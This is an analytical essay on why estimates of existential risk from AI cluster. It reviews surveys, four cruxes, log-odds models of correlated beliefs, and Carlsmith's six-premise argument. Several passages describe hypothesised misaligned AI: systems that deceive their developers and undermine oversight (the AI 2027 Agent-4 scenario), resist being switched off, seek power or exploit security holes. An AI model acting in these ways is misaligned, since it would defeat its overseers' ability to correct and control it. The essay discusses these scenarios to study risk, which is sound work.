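# Why beliefs about AI risk come in bundles: correlated cruxes, coherence and opposed worldviews

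## Risk estimates, cruxes and worldviews

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse or disempowerment of humanity. The probability of such a catastrophe is informally called "P(doom)". Estimates from people who have thought about the subject for years span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at 0%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two early writers on AI risk, at almost 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99%.

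People who think catastrophe is likely also tend to expect fast progress, to think AI systems are hard to control, and to doubt that governments will cope, while those who think it unlikely tend to disagree on all three points. This seems odd at first, because the questions belong to different fields, and expertise in one gives no special authority on the others. How fast research speeds up is partly a question of economics, how a trained network behaves is a question of machine learning, and how a parliament reacts to a warning is a question of politics.

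### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Famous individuals are a poor guide to how opinion is distributed, since journalists seek out people with striking views. The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled people who publish AI papers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

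The researchers surveyed gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three wordings of the question, 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reads the survey's chart as showing that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and that the highest answers reached 100%.

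In the 2023 round the median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%, based on the 1,321 people who answered that wording, out of the 2,778 researchers covered by *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median's later rise to 10% probably doesn't mean that worry doubled in a year. The mean rose by only about two points, and people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already noted that one of the 2022 medians was close to the divide between those two answers. AI Impacts also randomly varied the wording in 2023, and its *FAQ* puts the medians for the three versions at 5% or 10%. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave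 at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The newer figure of 51% is at the top of that range.

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those who were worried or irritated may have answered more often than the rest. Portfolio adds that the sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. Some of these researchers give high estimates. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research in 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss. But the interviewees are not representative of employees at these companies, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts and ended up with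 a disproportionate number of safety staff, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania notes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not a representative sample.

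The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, recruited about 170 participants for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online discussions with other members of their own group, and typically spent dozens of hours in total. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Long debate did little to narrow this gap, so haste or ignorance of the opposing case does not explain it. In 2023 the Institute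 recruited two opposed groups to find out what does.

### Comparing the numbers

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. A figure of 10% can mean at least three things. The median respondent to AI Impacts gave it as the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030. "Catastrophe" there means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Humanity could recover from such a loss, whereas Grey and Segerie (2025),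 in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "existential" only for losses from which it never could.

Different definitions don't explain most of the disagreement, though, because answers vary just as widely when everyone is asked the same question. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the probability between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

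Percentages also make people's beliefs look closer than they are. For example, 0.38% and 3% differ by less than three percentage points. Log-odds are a better scale for beliefs. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A new piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by the ratio of its probability if catastrophe is coming to its probability if it is not. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the effects of independent pieces of evidence add on this scale.

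In log-odds, using natural logarithms, 0.38% becomes −5.6, 3% becomes −3.5, 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes +4.6. The superforecasters and the AI experts are 2.1 units apart, the same distance that separates 3% from 20%. If both learn something ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, the superforecaster goes from 0.38% to about 3.7% and the expert from 3% to about 24%. Both have moved by 2.3 units of log-odds, although the superforecaster's estimate rose by about three percentage points and the expert's by about twenty-one.

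### Four cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. Much of the argument about AI risk is over four such questions.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI systems will take over AI research and advance beyond human understanding within a year or two. Someone who expects a slow takeoff thinks the same progress will take decades, because experiments need chips, money and time however clever the experimenter is. Opinion was far from consensus either way in 2022, when the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey thought there was an "about even chance" that one argument for an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, was broadly right.

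Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. People who think alignment is hard argue that developers can reward only the behaviour they see, so a system may learn to satisfy its testers while pursuing something else, without anyone finding out in time. People who think it is easier expect bad behaviour to show up early, in systems too weak to do much harm, and expect engineers to train it out the way they fix other faults.

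Goal-directedness is the degree to which an AI system acts as an agent pursuing goals rather than as a tool. In a survey, Field asked 111 AI experts to rate statements that express the two ends of this range. The statement at the high end is "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and the one at the low end is "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives".

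Institutional competence is how well companies, governments and societies notice and respond to danger, and a higher estimate of it implies a lower risk. Someone who rates it highly expects laboratories to stop when a warning sign appears and regulators to make the reluctant ones stop too, while someone who rates it low expects rivals to keep racing despite the warning. Recent events can support either view. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. An optimist may see this as institutions starting to work. SMARTmania reports that Irving considered it too little, arguing that the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that any of them could stop on its own.

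In practice the four are hard to separate. Another of Field's statements is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Anyone who agrees with it has to assume that the system will not resist, that its operators will notice the bad behaviour, and that they will be willing to switch off something profitable. The statement therefore combines goal-directedness, alignment and institutional competence, and a respondent who ticks "disagree" does not reveal which of them led to that answer.

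A low estimate also does not show which crux produced it. *The Economics of p(doom)* includes stylised scenarios, based on admittedly rough guesses, that are meant to match the views of well-known sceptics. One, "Nothing Ever Changes", yields the superforecasters' 0.38%, and its title suggests a world that changes slowly. Another, "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", represents LeCun's view and yields about 0.01%, and its title suggests that developers will not build dangerous AI.

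A worldview is a set of linked beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as evidence, that shapes many separate judgments. Field describes two worldviews among AI experts, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. A camp is a group of people whose answers are close together and separated by a gap from those of another group. Two worldviews can exist without two camps if most people hold a mixture of both. Whether the survey answers show such a gap is disputed.

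### Two meanings of "correlated"

The claim that the cruxes are correlated can mean two things. It can mean that one person's estimate for one crux depends on how another turns out. For example, she thinks misalignment is more likely if takeoff is fast, perhaps because there would be less time to find mistakes. It can also mean that views covary across people, so that those who expect a fast takeoff also tend to think alignment is hard. Writers on AI risk easily confuse the two, but neither implies the other, as the invented people below show. Each gives a chance of fast takeoff, and then a chance that the resulting AI system is misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its developers intend.

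| Person | Fast takeoff | Misaligned, if takeoff is fast | Misaligned, if takeoff is slow | Misaligned, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 54% | 24% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 36% | 6% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 84% | 54% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 66% | 36% | 60% |
| E | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| F | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last column averages the two before it, weighted by the probability the person assigns to each kind of takeoff. For A, that is 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 24% = 30%.

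In a population with equal numbers of A, B, C and D, everyone believes that a fast takeoff raises the chance of misalignment by 30 percentage points, so the two are strongly dependent within each person's beliefs. Yet the covariance across people is zero. Knowing that someone expects a fast takeoff doesn't help predict her overall probability of misalignment, since B and D both expect one but put that probability at 30% and 60%.

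In a population of E's and F's, no one thinks the speed of takeoff has any bearing on alignment. But anyone who learns a person's answer to one question can perfectly predict that person's answer to the other.

If a survey collects only overall answers (the second and last columns), researchers cannot tell what produced a pattern like the one in E's and F's answers. One possible cause is dependence. If everybody agreed that misalignment has a 40% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a slow one, people who put fast takeoff at 20% would give misalignment a 16% chance overall, and people who put it at 80% would give it 34%. The two answers would covary across people because each person thinks misalignment depends on takeoff speed. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to ask each respondent how likely misalignment is if takeoff is fast and how likely it is if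 takeoff is slow.

There are three possible explanations for why the answers come in bundles, and more than one may be true. The first is logical connection, where an answer to one question is a reason for a certain answer to another, as with the shortage of time after a fast takeoff. The second is a latent variable, an unmeasured trait or belief that pushes a person's answers to several questions in the same direction even if the questions are logically unrelated. A general trust in theoretical arguments might be one such variable. The third is mutual adjustment, in which people gradually revise their beliefs until they fit together, either because of coherence pressure (the tendency to make one's beliefs support one another) or because friends and colleagues already hold the whole set.

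## How the main questions about AI risk depend on one another

Good reasoning alone would produce some bundling, and the stronger the logical links between the cruxes, the more it would produce. Most of these links hold only under assumptions that one side or the other rejects, and informed people disagree even about the direction of a few.

### Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Engineers mostly learn to make a technology safe by watching it go wrong. In a slow takeoff, they see many generations of AI systems, each a little more capable than the last, and can correct faults while the systems are still too weak to do great harm. In a fast takeoff, they get few such chances. For this reason, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, a post from a project that maps arguments about AI risk, treats misalignment as more likely the faster AI progresses. A sudden jump in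 ability would cause further problems, several of which appear in *takes on takeoff*. Methods that worked before the jump may stop working after it, and their earlier success may have made developers overconfident. Plans in which one AI system supervises a slightly smarter successor also fail if the successor is much smarter.

A takeoff can be fast without involving a jump, though. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in this model is continuous, so each new system could have a supervisor almost as capable as itself. But researchers would have only about four years to work out how to supervise these systems.

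The link weakens if developers solve alignment before human-level AI exists, because they would have little left to fix during the takeoff. It also weakens if AI systems accept correction by default, or if early ones speed up safety research more than they speed up everything else. A slow takeoff can also be dangerous. Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, describe a "creeping failure" in which each step towards relying on AI makes economic sense, but small problems build up until the system collapses or drifts away from human values. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise puts less weight than some earlier work on an extremely rapid escalation in ability. So a person who stops believing in a fast takeoff has a reason to lower her estimate of the risk, but not to nearly zero.

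### Goal-directedness and alignment difficulty

The main argument here is instrumental convergence, the thesis that sufficiently capable and rational agents will pursue many of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. Suppose one AI system's final goal is to prove theorems and another's is to run a profitable mine. More computers and money would help both, and neither could pursue its goal if its operators switched it off. So both have a reason to gather resources, stay switched on and gain influence over anyone who might interfere, although nobody gave them those aims.

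If the thesis is right, small mistakes in alignment become much more serious. A faulty tool gives bad results until someone notices, but an agent with a faulty goal has a reason to stop people from noticing, because they would change the goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into separate premises, attributes similar reasoning to Yudkowsky: a sufficiently intelligent AI would rather exploit a security hole than ask people to copy it, because asking is slow and might alert them.

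Much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI will be an agent of this kind. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sets out one argument that it will. In this argument, a superintelligent AI would act as if it were maximising a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), because acting otherwise is demonstrably irrational, and nobody can write down a utility function that precisely describes human values. One alternative is "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems are superhuman together but none has lasting goals that reach across domains. Cottier and Shah also record two replies. Unified agents may work better, which would give developers an incentive to build them, or agents may emerge by accident, much as natural selection optimised for reproduction but produced humans who often pursue pleasure instead.

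AI systems could turn out to be agents without being misaligned. An agent with the right goals would also collect resources, but would use them as its developers intended. Goal-directedness makes errors in alignment harder to find and more damaging, but it doesn't cause them.

### Takeoff speed and institutional response

Governments tend to regulate after a problem appears, and they need time to draft, approve and enforce rules. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* therefore argues that a slow takeoff gives society a better chance to respond, though its writers don't fully accept the case they present. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) A fast takeoff may also let the leading developer get so far ahead that neither rivals nor governments can restrain it.

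However, the same post concedes that a slow takeoff probably brings in more developers and spreads powerful models more widely, which could make agreement harder. Takeoff speed may also depend on how competent institutions are. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. If institutions are competent enough to enforce such a limit, takeoff will be slow. One commenter on the post objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies cannot just choose a slow takeoff.

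A regulator might cope with ten years' notice but fail with six months', even though it is equally competent in both cases. Answers to a survey question about whether institutions will cope therefore reflect people's beliefs about takeoff speed as well as about institutions.

### Timelines and the kind of AI that gets built

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach roughly human level. They affect the other questions because human-level AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, while AI that arrives in forty years could come from a method nobody has thought of yet. Short timelines leave less time to prepare, but it is less clear whether they are bad news in other ways.

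*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, another post from the mapping project, argues that short timelines make a sudden jump more likely. If human-level AI is close, few breakthroughs remain. Assuming that all breakthroughs are about the same size, the last of three covers a much larger share of the remaining distance than the last of a hundred. But Altman, quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, thought short timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less "compute overhang", or spare computing power that developers can apply to a new method as soon as they find it. If they find the method later, the world will have made more chips by then, so the jump will be bigger.

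Takeoff speed can also affect timelines. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over Christiano's claim that "slower takeoff means faster progress", meaning that if AI improves gradually, systems well short of superintelligence will already be changing the world. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI's large effects to be further in the future.

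People similarly disagree about whether short timelines make alignment easier. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out that a few years earlier the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. Those agents would have pursued simple goals such as winning or surviving, and would have learned little about human values. Large language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text, and they are not agents pursuing goals "out of the box". On this view, someone who shortens her timelines because language models work so well should also become more optimistic about alignment.

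But the advantage may not last. A developer who wants a system to do a month's work unattended has a reason to train it to pursue goals. A system can also know what people want without being motivated to provide it. Two careful people could therefore watch the same progress in language models, shorten their timelines by the same amount and change their minds about alignment in opposite directions.

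### Following a path through the maps

Cottier and Shah drew many of these links in a diagram. Its boxes are contested hypotheses, such as "Will the first AGI be a goal-directed agent?", and arrows lead from them to other hypotheses, failure scenarios and research approaches. The arrows stand for evidence or "soft relations", so a reader can accept a hypothesis and still reject what it points to. The diagram leaves out ideas that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers at the time. One commenter noticed that it also leaves out whether AI developers will be careful by default, which is part of institutional competence.

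*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended the diagram after a literature review and conversations with experts, and added software that can represent probabilities. An arrow in this model means that learning the answer to one question should change how likely we think each answer to another is, whether or not the first causes the second.

One path in the diagram runs from takeoff speed to "correct course as we go", the question of whether people will catch and fix dangerous behaviour as it appears. A faster takeoff makes success less likely. The path then leads to misaligned AI, which requires that human-level AI exists, that course correction fails and that nobody has aligned the AI ahead of time. It reaches catastrophe if the misaligned AI also gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. The reader assigns a probability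 at each box, then looks for other arrows leading into it. One such arrow runs from takeoff speed to decisive strategic advantage, because faster growth widens the leading project's lead.

Some invented numbers show how far a single disagreement travels along this path. Two people put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% and 80%, and agree on everything else:

- Course correction fails 70% of the time after a fast takeoff and 40% of the time after a slow one.
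- Nobody aligns AI ahead of time.
- Misaligned AI leads to catastrophe half the time.

The chance of catastrophe is then 35% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one, so their overall estimates are 23% and 32%. These estimates differ by only 9 points, although the two disagree by 60 points about takeoff.

The gap grows if takeoff speed also affects the last step. Suppose both people think misaligned AI leads to catastrophe 70% of the time after a fast takeoff and 30% of the time after a slow one. If q is the probability of a fast takeoff, the overall estimate is 49% × q + 12% × (1 − q), which gives 19% for one and 42% for the other. With these links, the estimate can only range from 12%, for someone certain of a slow takeoff, to 49%, for someone certain of a fast one. Disagreement about takeoff alone therefore cannot produce both LeCun's 0% and Yampolskiy's 99%. People that far apart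 must also disagree about other boxes or about how strong the arrows are.

Some paths to catastrophe don't go through most of these boxes. In one, which the project calls "Extreme Moloch", AI does what its owners want, and competition between the owners destroys most of what people value. Someone could think alignment is easy and still find this path likely.

### Two complete packages

In April 2025 two groups published nearly complete sets of answers to the main questions about AI risk within twelve days of each other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and described how this might happen in a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and used "normal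 technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they aimed to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Months, once AI automates AI research | Decades, with no fast takeoff |
| Goal-directedness | AI systems develop something like a drive for self-preservation | People and organisations stay in control of AI |
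| Alignment difficulty | Each generation is harder to supervise, and one deceives its developers | Alignment helps, and so do other means of control |
| Institutional competence | A shrinking group of people has less and less say | Society has work to do but is on track |

The answers in each column support one another. In *AI 2027*, automated research shortens the steps to superintelligence to months, and the people in charge fall behind. A system called Agent-4 then pretends to comply while it undermines oversight and prepares to shape its successor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, AI's effects take decades, so people have time to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises that essay as predicting that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI. The journalist Derek Thompson describes the historical argument that new technologies often go through a period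 of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did in the United States.

The beliefs in each column support one another, but not conclusively. The same critic doesn't accept that AI is continuous with past technologies just because its impacts arrive gradually, or that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. A reader of *AI 2027* could accept that automated research speeds everything up and still expect Agent-4 to be aligned.

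The two teams later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), after some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current systems will go on being misaligned in ways tests often miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

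The teams are therefore closer on alignment than they appear in the table. Kokotajlo's team expects other means of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect systems like that any time soon, so the teams seem to disagree about alignment partly because they have different systems in mind.

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly about recursive self-improvement, the loop of AI improving AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years and calls this the "biggest disagreement". Narayanan and Kapoor think that bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, would hold it back, though they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. The two sides agree about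 much of what would follow from strong AGI but disagree about whether it is coming soon, and to that extent their different bundles of beliefs are what good reasoning would produce.

Expected dates have been easier to revise than other beliefs about AI risk. When *AI 2027* came out, the median years in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025, according to Kapoor and colleagues, the medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, but all three still thought that solving alignment was extremely important. Both teams have continued their work since then. AXRP's *50* (2026), an August interview with Lifland, covers his current view of takeoff and mentions a newer project, *AI 2040*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announces a book for 2027.

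### Positions that break the packages

Several well-known positions mix answers from different bundles, which suggests that the answers don't entail one another. For example, OpenAI's strategy, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs it, combined short timelines with a slow takeoff and some optimism about alignment. Part of the optimism came from the hope that each generation of AI could help align the next.

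*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but without a sudden jump and with many comparably powerful systems in the world. Even so, he estimates the risk at about 50%. According to the same post, the economist Robin Hanson rejects an intelligence explosion but still expects advanced AI to make the economy double in size every few weeks or months.

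The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, considers human extinction the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt AI development. Even this pessimistic position depends on governments being able to do something very difficult, although one can call for a halt without expecting it to happen. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may still be right.

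### How much logic explains

Very few of the links between these questions are logical entailments. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving this century cannot consistently put the chance of a catastrophe this century that requires such AI above 20%. Nor can someone who is sure that AI will never have goals think that it will hide its goals from its developers. Such rules exclude only a few extreme combinations of beliefs.

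Most of the links are probabilistic. A fast takeoff is a reason to expect alignment to be harder and governments to respond worse, and goal-directedness is a reason to expect errors that are harder to detect. These links justify moderate bundling in the familiar direction. The links from timelines justify less, because people can reasonably read the same evidence in opposite ways. If belief in short timelines correlates strongly with pessimism about alignment, something besides logic is probably contributing.

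The weakest logical link is between alignment difficulty and institutional competence. If alignment is harder, institutions must be more competent to handle it, so the risk is higher at any given level of competence. But the difficulty of alignment is not evidence that institutions are less competent.

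## How correlated answers widen the spread of estimates

Logic justifies only moderate correlations between people's answers, but even moderate correlations can push their estimates of the risk far apart. An estimate combines answers to many questions, so when someone is gloomy about some cruxes and hopeful about others, the answers partly cancel and the estimate ends up somewhere in the middle. Someone who is gloomy about every crux ends up with a higher estimate because no hopeful answers offset the gloomy ones.

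### Multiplying five conditions

Suppose catastrophe requires five conditions, and everyone gives each condition a probability of either 0.8 or 0.3, assuming the earlier ones hold. A person's estimate of the risk is the product of the five numbers. If people choose between 0.8 and 0.3 as though tossing a coin for each condition separately, their estimates are as follows:

| Conditions given 0.8 | Share of people | Estimate of the risk |
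|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 31% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.65% |
| 0 | 3% | 0.24% |

Most people end up between about 2% and 5%. If each person instead tosses the coin only once and uses the result for all five conditions, half of them say 33% and half say 0.24%. Yet opinion on each condition is the same as before, with half the people at 0.8 and half at 0.3.

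The average estimate also rises, from 5% to 16.5%. A survey's mean can therefore go up because people's answers have become more correlated, even if opinion on each separate question hasn't changed.

### Adding up log-odds

A more general model, which uses log-odds, allows for people who give a mix of answers and for arguments about AI risk that aren't chains of conditions. Everyone starts with the same log-odds, and each person's answer to each crux raises or lowers them. Let d be the number of cruxes, s² the variance across people in the shift each crux causes, and r the correlation between the shifts from any two cruxes.

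The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. There are d variances of s² and d(d − 1)/2 pairs, each with a covariance of r·s², so:

total variance = d·s² + d(d − 1)·r·s² = d·s²·(1 + (d − 1)r)

If there are six cruxes with s² = 0.25, each typically moves a person's estimate by half a unit of log-odds, enough to take someone from 50% to 62%. The total variance is 1.5 if r = 0 and 5.25 if r = 0.5. If the population is centred on 50%, the middle two-thirds of people fall between 23% and 77% when r = 0, and between 9% and 91% when r = 0.5. The share of people below 10% or above 90% rises from about 7% to about a third.

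The larger variance also changes the shape of the distribution when people report percentages, because percentages place people at the extremes closer together. A normal distribution has fewer people at its extremes, but if the variance is large enough, the reported percentages still cluster near 0% and 100%.

The exact threshold is a variance of 2. Write x for log-odds and σ² for the total variance, and centre the normal distribution on x = 0. The density on the probability scale is the normal density at x divided by p(1 − p). Its peaks and dips are where the slope of its logarithm is zero, which happens when

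tanh(x/2) = x/σ²

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. One solution is always x = 0, or 50%. At that point the left side has a slope of 1/2, and the right side, a straight line, has a slope of 1/σ². If the left side is steeper, it rises above the line just after x = 0 and crosses it again as it levels off. By symmetry, there is another crossing at negative x. So there are two more solutions exactly when 1/2 > 1/σ², or σ² > 2. These two are peaks, and 50% becomes the dip between them.

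At a variance of 5.25, the peaks are at about 0.6% and 99.4%. With these six cruxes, any correlation above about 0.07 produces two peaks, although they are barely noticeable just above that level. In log-odds, the same people's estimates still form a single hump. A chart of percentages can therefore seem to show two camps because of the scale alone.

This happens most easily when opinion is centred near 50%, but the medians in the AI Impacts surveys are 5% or 10%. With the same variance and a centre of 10%, the model gives one peak very close to zero and a long tail of higher estimates.

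### From 0.12% to 20% in six steps

The concerned and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2023 gave median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. In odds, these are 0.25 and 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208. Six cruxes that each multiply the odds by about 2.4, the sixth root of 208, could produce this gap without any single enormous disagreement. Applied one at a time, they would raise the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 0.29%, 0.71%, 1.7%, 4%, 9% and finally 20%.

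A factor of 2.4 is a modest disagreement, enough to move someone from 50% to 71%. But all six disagreements must point the same way to produce the gap between the medians. Someone who sides with the concerned group on three cruxes and with the sceptics on the other three would be at 1.7%. In the log-odds model above, about one random pair of people in 500 would be as far apart as these medians if r = 0, and one in ten if r = 0.5.

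The gap does not show how many cruxes produced it, because a single disagreement worth a factor of 208 would produce the same gap. The six cruxes must also be separate considerations. If someone raises her estimate because she distrusts AI companies when she considers alignment difficulty, and again when she considers institutional competence, she has counted that distrust twice.

### Which outcome is the default

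Two people can even agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both think that four independent things each have a 50% chance of going wrong. One believes catastrophe happens only if all four go wrong, so she puts the risk at 0.5⁴, or 6%. The other believes humanity survives only if all four go right, so he puts survival at 6% and the risk at 94%. Their odds differ by a factor of 225, more than the factor between the concerned and sceptical groups.

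She treats survival as the default, while he treats catastrophe as the default. But if the four things either all hold or all fail, both arrive at 50%. Dependence between the steps brings these two people's estimates closer together, whereas correlation between answers across a population spreads estimates out.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk with a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product was about 5%. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

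Open Philanthropy asked others to review the argument, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the responses. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of Eli Lifland, the researcher Ben Garfinkel and an anonymous software engineer.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Garfinkel | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI agents becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 30% | 90% |
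| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 15% | 80% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 75% | 70% |
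| Overall | 5% | 30% | 0.4% | 2% |

Lifland's estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's, although they differ by at most a factor of five on any one premise. The ratio is this large because Lifland is higher on all six premises. The engineer's answers are more mixed. They are higher than Lifland's on three premises, but the engineer thinks AI is unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage and so ends up at 2%.

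The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a number for each of the six premises. If their answers to different premises were uncorrelated, the variance of the logarithm of their products should be about the sum of the variances of the logarithms of the six answers. The actual variance is a little more than twice that sum, with or without the reviewer at 0.00002%. Correlated answers would produce this pattern, though nine people chosen by a funder are weak evidence about anyone else.

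Carlsmith found a similar effect in his own uncertainty. His result ranged from about 1% with low-end numbers for the premises to about 40% with high-end numbers. Sampling from a range for each premise gave a somewhat narrower spread, but he noted that this method misses some of the correlations.

In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed the same argument, and their answers did not form the usual bundle. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and lower on the last three. They gave the alignment premise 58%, but put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate until humanity was disempowered at 5%. Their overall estimate was 1%.

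### The multiple-stage fallacy

Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. His review raised a worry about what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which breaking a prediction into steps makes it look less likely than it is. In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says people forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or don't adjust far enough when they try. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

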